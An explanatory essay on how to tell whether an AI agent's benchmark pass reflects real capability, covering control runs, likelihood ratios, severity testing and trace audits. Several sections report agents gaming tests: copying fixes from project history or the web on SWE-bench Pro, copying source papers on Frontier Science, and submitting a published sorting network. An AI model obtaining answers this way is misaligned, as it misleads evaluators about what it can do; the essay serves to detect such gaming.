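| Shell off, everything else on | Pass | Fail | The shell is still on, or the grader ignores which tool started the program |
| Shell on, each other route off in turn | Pass | Pass | The shell depends on the tool that the evaluator removed |
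| Shell off, agent told to pass anyway | Pass | Fail | The list of alternate routes is incomplete |

The reference script gives the same result on both tests, and so does the empty agent. An evaluator who ran only these two controls would miss the flaw in the time question, which appears only when the shell is off.

With the shell off, an assistant may still start `/opt/mark` from a local Python tool, and the process log will record this. If the grader passes this run, the grader has a fault that testing with the shell on would not reveal.

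The attacking agent in the bottom row also has no shell. If it had one, it might use it to forge the logs, but doing so would show that it has a shell, so the test would reach a true conclusion from forged evidence. In most other tests, the attacker should have everything the real system has.

### What a shortcut adds to a score

Benchmark designers also want to know how much a false pass inflates a score. The Mislead gap, *G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>, measures this for a single case. *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut, which has already been reported. *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without the shortcut, which somebody still has to obtain. Shao and colleagues accept a rerun after a repair, a run with the shortcut removed, a paired comparison from the benchmark's own builders, or a comparison with runs that did not use the source.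 Where none of these exists, they report the fault and leave *G* undefined. They had a comparison for five cases, including two from EdgeBench, a benchmark of how agents learn from real-world environments.

| Case | Shortcut | Where *S*<sub>intended</sub> comes from | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty file | Rescoring after a validity check | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | Loophole in the scoring | Scores from the benchmark's builders | 0.859 |
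| EdgeBench | Feedback that reveals hidden targets | Scores from the benchmark's builders | 0.835 |
| Causal-discovery probe | Causes listed before effects | Data without the revealing order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Source papers on the web | Runs on the same tasks without the sources | 0.447 |

Frontier Science is the most instructive of these, because the agents did something that researchers do every day. The benchmark should measure whether a model can work out the answer to a research question. Many runs instead found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, so

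*G* = 0.850 − 0.403 = 0.447.

On this reckoning, the shortcut supplied slightly more than half of the 0.850.

Shao and colleagues describe this as the effect of removing access to the answers. However, the gap of 0.447 is exactly the difference between the averages of two groups of runs, which the team had sorted by how closely they matched the source. If the number comes from there, the team never removed access, and the comparison is weaker than a control run. A model that derived the right result unaided would also match the paper fairly closely, unlike one that got it wrong, so part of the gap could be the ordinary difference between right and wrong answers. To separate that difference from the effect of access, an evaluator would have to give the same model the same questions again with the source papers blocked.

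The mean of the five gaps is 0.75, which isn't a reliable estimate of the typical inflation of an agent benchmark. The cases are in the table because someone had already found a shortcut and had a score to compare it with. A shortcut that the agent ignored, like the stored match count in AutoLab, has a gap of zero and doesn't appear. The causal-discovery case is a probe that the team built to display the fault. The gaps are also measured differently, since the WildClawBench figure is one submission and the Frontier Science figure compares averages over many runs. The five cases show that a shortcut can supply most or all of a score, but not how often this happens, and Shao and colleagues decline to extrapolate from them.

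Subtracting suspicious passes from the original score, instead of rerunning the test, can underestimate *S*<sub>intended</sub>. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Subtracting these leaves about 61%, which is probably too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks without access to the answers. A rerun with the later history deleted would show where between 61% and 81.4% its score belongs.

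### When a lower score has two explanations

A control run is easy to interpret when the result stays the same, because the test didn't need whatever the evaluator removed. A lower score is harder to interpret, because removing a tool may lower it either by closing a shortcut or by taking away something the task legitimately requires.

If an evaluator cuts off web access for Frontier Science, the model loses physical constants, descriptions of methods and background reading along with the paper that contains the answer. A lower score might mean that the model had been copying the answer, or that it needs reference material to do research, as most human researchers do. Blocking only the source paper is more precise, but later papers and review articles may repeat its results. It may be worth running both tests to get an upper and a lower estimate of the model's research ability, since the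 narrow removal can leave the shortcut in place while the broad one interferes with honest work.

OSWorld has a more complicated version of the same problem. One of its tasks asks the agent to close a frozen program "from the command line", so an agent without a terminal will fail however well it handles windows and menus. Blocking the terminal is also difficult, because an evaluator who stops the agent from starting new programs will also stop it from opening the spreadsheet application.

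Removing each interface separately, and comparing the results task by task, resolves some of this. Take the tasks that an agent passes with both interfaces:

| Without the terminal | Without the graphical interface | What the pass says about graphical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The agent needed the graphical interface, so the pass is good evidence |
| Fail | Pass | The terminal was enough, so the pass is no evidence |
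| Pass | Pass | Either interface was enough, or neither was necessary |
| Fail | Fail | The task needs both interfaces, or the removals broke something else |

Removing only the terminal causes the same drop for a task that can be done with the terminal alone as for a task that needs both interfaces. The run without the graphical interface distinguishes the two. This requires a second full set of runs, with several repetitions in each set because agents often pass a task once and fail it the next time.

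The tasks that fail under both removals remain ambiguous, because a removal may have broken something else. To check, the evaluator can add a few comparison tasks that need everything except the removed capability. With the shell off, for example, the assistant should still be able to read a file, answer a question about it and call its other tools. If it can, its failure on `/opt/mark` is probably due to the missing shell. Otherwise, the change has damaged the harness, and the failure doesn't show whether the task needs the shell. If the assistant passes again once the shell is back on, the evaluator can rule out an unrelated fault that arose in the meantime.

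A model may also react to being told that it has fewer tools by becoming more cautious or stopping sooner. The evaluator can measure this effect with a sham removal, which takes away a tool the task doesn't require, such as a calendar. If the score falls by five points without the calendar and by thirty without the terminal, the loss of the terminal itself accounts for roughly twenty-five of those thirty points.

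Some capabilities can't be removed separately. If a harness runs its shell and its Python tool through the same service, no setting will disable only one of them, so the evaluator has to broaden the claim to cover both.

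## How much a pass should raise confidence

Few tests exclude every alternate route, and control runs often show that a system without the intended capability still passes some of the time. A pass can be evidence even so. Its strength depends on how much more often systems pass with the capability than without it, which the *likelihood ratio* (LR) expresses as a number:

LR = P(pass given the capability) / P(pass without it).

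At a ratio of 1, systems with and without the capability pass equally often, so a pass should not change the evaluator's confidence. If no system without the capability could pass, the denominator would be zero and one pass would prove the capability. This is the strict condition P → C, which the time question did not meet. Most real tests fall between these two cases.

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 assistants for the current time, and 100 of them have a shell. Of those 100, 95 answer correctly. So do 71 of the 100 without a shell, because they have other ways to get the time. Assistants with a shell account for 95 of the 166 passes, so a pass should raise the evaluator's confidence that an assistant has a shell only from 50% to 57%.

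*Bayes' rule* does the same calculation for any starting point. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. The rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × LR.

Here that gives 1 × 95/71, or about 1.34. Odds of 1.34 equal a probability of 1.34/(1 + 1.34), which is 57% again. Statisticians call the starting probability the *prior* and the result the *posterior*.

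### The shell tests in numbers

An assistant without a shell fails the test only if every alternate route fails. If the routes are independent and have probabilities *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

P(pass without it) = 1 − (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>)…

The figures that follow are assumptions, not measurements. An assistant with a shell passes each test with probability 0.95, and the prior is 0.5. Among assistants without a shell, half have the time in their instructions, 40% have a clock or search tool, and a guess succeeds 2% of the time. For the time question, this gives

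1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.706.

When a secret is planted in a file, the only route is a file-reading tool, with a probability of 0.3. When the evaluator checks for an effect in the environment, the known routes are closed, and a probability of 0.02 allows for routes nobody thought of.

| Test | P(pass without a shell) | LR for a pass | P(shell) after a pass | P(shell) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
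| Current time | 0.706 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Planted secret | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Checked effect | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

As the last column shows, failing the time question lowers the probability from 50% to 15%, while a pass barely moves it.

The routes to the time may not be independent, since a company that supplies a timestamp may be more likely to supply a clock tool too, or less likely because it sees no need for one. However much the routes overlap, their combined probability must be between 0.5, the probability of the most likely route, and 0.92, the sum of all three. The ratio is therefore between 1.03 and 1.9, so a pass on the time question is weak evidence in either case.

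The prior can matter as much as the test. If 1% of products of some kind have a shell, a pass on the checked effect raises the probability that a product has one to only 32%. Most passes in that group would be false, although the test is as good as before.

### Repeating the same test

Asking for the time five times gives weaker evidence than five independent tests would, because most of the 0.706 does not vary from run to run. About 70% of the assistants without a shell have a timestamp in their instructions or a clock tool, and they will pass all five times. Only the results of guessing vary between runs. Multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.706 for each of five passes would multiply them by 4.4 and raise the probability to 82%, which overstates the evidence.

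If each shell either always works or never does, the likelihood ratio for five passes is 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, compared with 1.35 for one pass. If shells fail at random 5% of the time, an assistant that relies on its shell will pass all five runs only 77% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.11. Five passes are then slightly weaker evidence than one, because copying a timestamp is more reliable than running a command.

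Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They used earlier experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. It falls after that because further agreement makes it increasingly likely that the line-up was biased.

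In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo recalls that observational studies repeatedly found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. Those women were also healthier, better educated and less obese than those who didn't take it, and all the observational studies shared that bias. A large randomised trial later found that the therapy increased the risk of heart disease.

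Repeating a test helps rule out routes that vary from run to run, such as guessing. It also shows how reliably a system passes, which a customer may well want to know. But the evaluator has to change the test or its conditions to learn more about whether the assistant has a shell.

### Longer nonces and unlisted routes

A nonce of *k* random bits reduces the chance of a blind guess to 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, but has no effect on a route that supplies the right answer. If *r* is the probability of such a route, then

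P(pass without it) = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is never lower than *r*. With *r* at 0.02, a nonce of 8 bits gives a ratio of about 40, and one of 16 bits gives 47.46. Going from 16 bits to 128 raises it only to 47.50. Halving *r* would double it.

Gunn and colleagues derive this formula for a test that cryptographic software uses to check whether a number is prime. Each round wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. But a memory error can flip one bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> after a month in ordinary memory, which is more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the risk calculated without memory errors. This chance stays the same however many rounds are run, but error-correcting memory can reduce it.

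Calculations of catastrophic risk have the same weakness. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An evaluator who quotes 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> as the chance of a false pass makes the same mistake, because the figure assumes the list of routes is complete.

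The hard part is estimating the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use journal retraction rates as a rough guide, which suggests that at least one paper in a thousand has a serious flaw. AI tests look worse. Zhu and colleagues found flaws in task validity in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. A flaw in a benchmark doesn't invalidate every task, so 70% would be far too high for a single test, but 2% is hard to justify for a test that nobody has tried to break. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the ratio for the checked effect falls from 47.5 to 9.5, and the posterior from 98% to 90%.

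### Tests with different weaknesses

Suppose the evaluator follows the planted secret with a second secret in another file. An assistant with a file-reading tool passes both, so the ratio stays at about 3. Now suppose the second test instead asks for the hash of a nonce in the question. The alternate route is then no longer a file-reading tool but a code tool on another machine, which 30% of the assistants without a shell have. If the two tools occur independently, the ratio for passing both tests is

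0.95<sup>2</sup> / (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 10,

and the posterior is 91%. The second test is no stronger than the first by itself, but it catches assistants that the first one misses.

Companies that supply one tool often supply others, which reduces the benefit of using two tests with different weaknesses. If 60% of the assistants with a file-reading tool also have the code tool, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The ratio is then about 5 and the posterior is 83%, which is still better than the result from two tests with the same weakness.

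Mayo illustrates the principle with bathroom scales. Before a trip, she weighed herself on three different scales. As a control, she also held three one-pound books, whose weight she already knew, and checked that each scale registered the extra weight. After the trip, all three scales showed a gain of at least four pounds and still weighed the books correctly. Any of the scales could be wrong, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three misstated her weight by a similar amount while weighing the books correctly. The conclusion that she gained weight is therefore more reliable than any single reading, an effect Mayo calls "lift-off".

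Several modest tests can raise confidence more than one that looks far stronger. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker ones that nominally add up to the same weight. Similarly, a single test with a likelihood ratio of ten billion nominally matches ten independent tests with a ratio of ten each. But if every test has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that lets anything pass, the single test's ratio drops to about 50, while the ten together still give nearly two billion. This assumes the flaws are independent. If all ten tests share one grader, and the 2% chance is that this grader is faulty, their combined ratio is also about 50.

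### Getting the missing figure from control runs

The top number of the ratio, the chance that an assistant with a shell passes, is rarely a problem. It can't exceed 1, and an evaluator can estimate it by testing a few assistants that certainly have a shell. A guess at the bottom number, the chance that an assistant without a shell passes, can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but an evaluator can measure it directly by running the test with the shell switched off.

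If such a system never passes in *n* runs, its true pass rate *p* is probably low but need not be zero. The chance of seeing no passes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at what statisticians call 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 60 runs passes, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 4.9%, because a system that passed 5% of the time would fail all 60 runs less than one time in twenty. With a numerator of 0.95, the likelihood ratio is then at least 19, which raises a prior of 50% to about 95%. It would take 149 runs without a pass to support the assumed figure of 2%.

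By running one assistant in one harness 60 times, an evaluator can estimate how often that combination passes without a shell, but not how many other products have a file-reading tool. If the assistant in the control happens to lack one, it will fail the planted-secret test all 60 times, and the evaluator may wrongly apply the 5% bound to products that would pass every time. To make a claim about products in general, the evaluator has to run the control on a random sample of products, and testing 60 different products is then much more informative than testing one product 60 times.

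*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. Good results in one environment guarantee nothing about results in others. The number of samples an evaluator needs grows in proportion to the number of environments if they are unrelated, but only logarithmically if they overlap enough for one pool of test items to represent them all. The proof covers a fixed model given different inputs. Changing the harness also changes the system under test, which probably makes results even harder to carry over.

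Wu and colleagues also show that claims about every possible case, such as "This assistant can run any command", are much harder to support. A model can make all its errors in a small set of cases that the evaluator never tries, and for some broad classes of model, no practical number of questions can distinguish it from a flawless one. This result applies to evaluators who see only the system's responses. An evaluator who can read the harness's code has more evidence. For example, a minute spent reading ZeroClaw's list of permitted commands would have revealed a limit that thousands of test commands might have missed.

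Several recent papers use Bayesian methods to estimate how often a model passes. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), a single run suggests that an agent can pass 17 of 27 web-search questions from GAIA. After repeated runs, the most probable number it passes more than 90% of the time is six. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) estimates where a new model ranks among reference models, using 20 questions in one comparison.

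These methods correct for luck, but a high pass rate can still come from a shortcut. The Berkeley agent that scored about 98% on GAIA without solving a task would look excellent however many times the test was repeated. The same statistics are more useful for control runs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting an average with an interval around it, and claiming a difference between two systems only if their intervals don't overlap. An evaluator could use this method to compare the same assistant with its shell on and off. If every pass rate is equally plausible beforehand, no passes in 60 runs gives an expected pass rate of 1/62, or 1.6%. This is the figure to use in Bayes' rule, since the 4.9% bound is deliberately cautious.

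### Severity

Mayo's own theory of evidence is about how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Under her *severity requirement*, which she restates in *Severe Testing* (2025), data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

For a test with only two outcomes, the second condition means that P(pass without the capability) must be low. Most of the faults in the shell tests therefore count as faults under both severity and the likelihood ratio. The time question meets the first condition, because an assistant with a shell usually answers correctly, but it fails the second. When the harness always supplies a timestamp, the question is what Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test".

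Bayes' rule and severity differ in how they treat the prior. Suppose the documentation has already made an evaluator 99% sure that an assistant has a shell. After a correct answer to the time question, Bayes' rule gives 99.3%. Someone who reads only that number might think the test had confirmed the claim, when nearly all the confidence came from the documentation. Severity separates how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested, so a very probable claim can still count as poorly tested. But anyone deciding whether to rely on the assistant needs a probability, or at least a judgement that takes the documentation into account, and severity doesn't provide one.

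The approaches also treat rival explanations differently. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and Mayo objects that it can strongly favour one of them when both are poor. If an evaluator compares "has a shell" only with "is guessing", a correct time gives a ratio of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, the same as for the checked effect. A widely used scale based on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's work labels this "very strong evidence". But the evaluator has left out two rival explanations, that the model read the timestamp or used the clock tool. Mayo accepts that this is a problem with how people use such ratios as tests, not with Bayesian inference in general.

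Listing every rival explanation doesn't fully remove the disagreement. The 0.3 for the planted secret is an average over assistants with a file-reading tool, which nearly always pass, and assistants without one, which almost never do. Applying Bayes' rule requires that average, and therefore an estimate of how common the tool is. A severe tester would instead consider each way the claim could be false and ask whether the test would have exposed it. A pass on the planted-secret test does nothing to rule out a file-reading tool, even if such tools are rare. The severe tester's approach is more useful for designing a test because it identifies what to fix.

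Severity also depends on what the evaluator claims. In one of Mayo's examples, 100 readings of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is above 151 passes with a severity of 0.84, but the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Similarly, a passed `/opt/mark` test can be a severe test of the claim that this assistant can start this program through its shell, but a very weak test of the claim that it can start any program.

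Mayo and Bayesians disagree most sharply about evaluators who choose their evidence after seeing the result. Suppose an evaluator searches a container after the run for signs that a shell might have left, such as a temporary file or a changed date. If there are 40 possible signs, and each appears independently in 5% of runs without a shell, at least one will appear in 87% of those runs. A ratio based only on the sign the evaluator found can still appear to be strong evidence of a shell. Mayo would reject it, because the search was likely to succeed whether or not the assistant had a shell. Bayesians can reply that such a claim deserves a low prior, or that the calculation should include the 39 signs that didn't appear. Mayo's answer to the first reply is that the method is poor at detecting errors, however plausible the claim was beforehand. The second reply works if the evaluator discloses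 the whole search. Naming the expected effect before the run, as the `/opt/mark` specification does, avoids the dispute.

Mayo proposes that researchers who report likelihood ratios, which statisticians call Bayes factors, also report how severely they tested the claim. For a shell test, that could mean reporting the number of control runs behind the ratio, the harnesses used for them, and any route the evaluator could not switch off.

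## Judging a finished run: passes by another route and failures despite the capability

A likelihood ratio describes how strong the evidence from a pass is on average. After a run, the evaluator also has the trace, which can show how the assistant passed in that case. Suppose two assistants give the correct time. One trace contains a call to `date` whose output matches the answer, and the other contains only the reply. Both runs get the same score, but only the first is good evidence that the assistant had shell access.

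Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody can trust an agent's score without examining the run's log. They say a complete log covers what the agent received before it acted, what it did at each step, what it submitted, and how the grader judged it. If the log of the time test leaves out the system prompt, for example, a reader can't tell whether that prompt gave the assistant the time.

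### Three links in the evidence

Before calling a pass false, an evaluator has to show that another route to passing was open, that the system used it, and that the grader credited the result. Shao and colleagues call these steps Expose, Exploit and Mislead.

An open route is a fault in the test, but it doesn't show that the agent used it. In one AutoLab task, the agent has to train the smallest neural network that evaluates positions in the game Connect-3 accurately enough. The set-up leaves the test answers in the agent's workspace, so a program could return those answers alongside a network with no parameters and get a perfect score. The surviving records don't show that the agent did this, so the team reports the open route and makes no claim about the score.

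A pass is not invalid just because the agent looked at something it shouldn't have seen. In some runs of MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, an agent read a file of withheld data but did not use it in its submission, so those passes stand. The exception is a faulty grader, which can produce a false pass even when the agent takes no shortcut, as with the empty chapter summary that received full marks.

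### HackDetect on a sorting network

Shao and colleagues use a procedure called HackDetect to check the three links after a run. They demonstrate it on the AutoLab task in which an agent had to search for a short sorting network for 16 inputs but submitted a published one with 60 steps.

1. The auditor collects the task description, the trace, the submission and the grader's output, along with a comparison score if one exists.
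2. The auditor works out what the task should measure, what the agent was allowed to use and what it should not have had. This task should measure search, but its own metadata identifies the 60-step network, which is also public.
3. A program picks out passages that might matter, such as a file the agent opened or an unusual score, and records where each one is. It is set to pick too many rather than too few, and it gives no verdict.
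4. A language model, the judge, examines one passage at a time. It can read more of the saved files but can't run commands, go online or change the score. It found that a public answer was available, that the agent had submitted that answer with no search of its own in the trace, and that the grader had awarded the full 1.0. It therefore marked the score as misleading.
5. Software checks that every event, file and line the judge cites really exists. A positive verdict also needs support from the grader's record.
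6. If there is a comparison score, the auditor calculates the gap *G* separately from the judge. There was none for the sorting network.

The judge also has to write one line stating what the task was meant to measure and what the score measured instead. In this case, the task was meant to measure independent search, but the score measured the recovery of a published network. Writing this line is useful even for evaluators who read every trace themselves, because they have to name the adjacent capability instead of just writing "cheating".

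The trace contains no search, which suggests that the agent used the public answer, but the agent could have searched in reasoning that the harness didn't save. The match with the published network is stronger evidence, particularly if the steps also match in order and position, because an independent search could easily find a different network of the same length.

### How accurate the judge is

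Shao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with labels that people had given to 53 traces from Frontier Science, the benchmark of research questions.

| Label given by people | Judge says misleading | Judge says not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out independently | 2 | 10 |
| Recalled without using any tool | 0 | 3 |

*Precision* is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, here 29 of 31, or 0.94. *Recall* is the share of the copied solutions that the judge flagged, here 29 of 38, or 0.76. The judge missed about a quarter of the copied solutions, so its counts for this benchmark are probably too low.

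The precision is inflated because most of these traces were copied. The judge also flagged two of the 12 independent solutions, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Its likelihood ratio is (29/38)/(2/12), or about 4.6. At that ratio, about 19% of flags would be correct on a benchmark where 5% of passes are copied. Twelve traces are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the rate varies between benchmarks. On a separate set of 21 MLS-Bench traces, the judge agreed with every human label.

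The full audit covers 2,385 traces. The table groups them by how the team chose them and what it found.

| Traces | Number | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science, passing runs only | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab, one per task | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| Five sets chosen because they looked suspicious | 478 | 55 (11.5%) |
| Four other sets with at least one positive | 557 | 21 (3.8%) |
| Five sets with no positives | 820 | 0 |

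The two highest rates are nearly identical but measure different things. On Frontier Science, a positive is a pass whose score the judge found misleading. On AutoLab, it is a task that leaves another route open, whether or not the agent took it. One AutoLab task times a sorting program on the same numbers in each of five trials, so a program could save its first result and reuse it. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program, but the task still counts among the 24. The AutoLab rate therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the scores are false.

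The five suspicious sets come from the SWE-bench family, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench. Their rates don't represent those benchmarks as a whole, because someone had already picked out the odd-looking runs. The sets with no positives show that the judge doesn't have a 17% false-alarm rate everywhere, since that rate would have produced about 137 flags in them. However, four of these five sets are internal test suites, which outsiders can't easily check.

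The judge is a language model, by default GPT-5.5, which also produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science traces. The judge flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's traces and 69.7% of those from the other model, Kimi-k2.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team varied the judge's settings and the amount of human review between batches, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

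SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real changes to software projects. An agent receives a project as it was before a change and has to write the change, and hidden tests check the result. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that develops coding models, used the benchmark to track a model during training. Over one weekend, the model's score jumped 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the public ranking. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way.

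The traces showed that this happened because the test environment still contained the project's later history, including the fix. In one run, the agent searched that history for the function it had to change, found the relevant commit and printed the whole fix. Poolside deleted the later history, but agents then looked for the fixes on GitHub, in web archives and in package registries, the public sites where programmers download software.

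Some of these attempts failed. One agent tried to download the history of Django, a web framework, and search it for the fix, but the command ended with an error. An evaluator who searched the traces for download commands without checking their output would have counted this attempt as copying.

Other cases are harder to classify. In a Terminal-Bench task to reproduce an image-rendering program, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill. The pass is false only if it is meant to show that the agent can write such a program unaided.

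In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how common the copying was. Jain's company, Cursor, sells a coding tool and its own model. An auditing agent read 731 SWE-bench Pro traces from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, without seeing which runs had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. The fix usually came from the public web, and much less often from the project's stored history.

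Shao and colleagues found far less copying on the same benchmark. Only 14 of their 130 traces were positive, although they had selected traces that looked suspicious and also used Opus 4.8 by default. The harness is a likely reason for the difference. Jain notes that the environments in his study predated a repair that removes later history, and that the amount of copying depends on the prompt. A copying rate, like a score, therefore describes a model in a particular set-up.

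Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, dropped its SWE-bench Pro tasks in June 2026. Its methodology page gives no reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that some models had copied solutions from the commit history. After DeepSWE replaced those tasks, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Copying may not explain the whole increase, since the new tasks also differ in other ways. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the makers of DeepSWE had audited the older benchmark and labelled some of its passes "CHEATED", so they had an interest in the result.

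For the terminal tasks in its current index, Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read the trace of every pass and sets the score to zero if the agent obtained the answer from outside. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* tells the judge to consider "what the agent obtained, not where it connected". Agents may install packages and read documentation. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out keeps its score.

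That is the right rule for a claim about capability, because the failed search contributed nothing to the answer. A test of whether the agent is inclined to cheat should count the attempt as well. Poolside was still deciding whether its judges should flag only successful cheating or failed attempts too.

### What a trace cannot show

A model can recall an answer from training without calling any tool, and the trace will then look the same as if it had worked the answer out, so reading more traces doesn't solve the problem. The three recalled solutions in the Frontier Science sample fell outside what HackDetect was built to catch. HackDetect did catch the sorting network, which may well be a similar case, but only because the answer was already known to be public and the match was so close. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called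 an older version of the coding benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

A trace also can't show whether the system needed the route it took. Jain reran the benchmark with the project history sealed and the web mostly blocked. Opus 4.8 had scored 87.1% in the original run. If 63% of those passes were copied, excluding them leaves 32%. In the rerun it scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve most of the tasks whose solutions it had looked up.

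The 73.0% is an imperfect measurement too, because blocking the web also removes documentation. The sealed harness also allowed access to package registries, one of the places where Poolside's agents had looked for solutions. But subtracting every suspicious pass would have given a much less accurate score. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop Jain reports on this benchmark, so the study doesn't seem to promote it.

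The shell test has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the system prompt contains the time and the assistant also runs `date`. Its answer matches both, so the evaluator can't tell from the trace which one it copied. The run still supports the claim about shell access, because the command ran, but it doesn't show whether the assistant relies on its tools when it has another source.

Another limitation of judges, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge, is that they find only the kinds of copying described to them. Poolside therefore still reads samples by hand and logs the agent's network requests. The log can reveal a download hidden in a script that looks harmless.

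An evaluator who finds a route in the traces may still be unable to close it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version of the benchmark that moves the project history to a hidden folder and blocks GitHub, and warns that these measures may be incomplete. An agent with a shell could search the disk and find the folder unless permissions prevent it.

### Failures despite the capability

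Making a test stricter after finding a false pass can cause a capable system to fail, and people are less likely to investigate a low score than a suspiciously high one.

The simplest reason an agent fails a task it can do is that the grader is out of date. In OSWorld's Chrome section, website changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues say this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points. The broken tasks made up 28.3% of the section, so that is almost the most any agent could have lost. Unless UI-TARS would have passed nearly all of the broken tasks, the 28-point figure is better read as an upper limit.

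SWE-bench Pro also has faults of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark.

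One of the broken tasks asks for a function that prints a table of contents. The instructions show one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The 30% counted as "broken" also includes tasks whose tests are so incomplete that an unfinished solution passes, so it is not an estimate of false failures. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so there may be more faults of both kinds.

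The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and copying could explain more. A model that copies the project's real fix will also copy the second space, while a model that works from the instructions will not include it. An overly strict test can therefore fail honest work and pass copied work, so the two faults are worse together than either would be alone.

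Kirgis and colleagues found an even higher share of faulty tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, the customer service simulation. They judged 25 of the section's 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. One booking, for instance, gave the same passenger two different names.

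They ran 13 agents and counted a task as passed only if an agent succeeded in all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. The average agent reliably passed ten of the sound tasks and fewer than one of the faulty ones. Some of this increase comes from the method, because the search for faults began with tasks that almost no agent could pass, and removing such tasks always raises the average. The team then checked every task by hand, which makes the result more convincing but doesn't fully remove the bias.

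An agent that says nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks on this same benchmark. Scores on one benchmark can be too high for some agents and too low for others, so an evaluator can't correct them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

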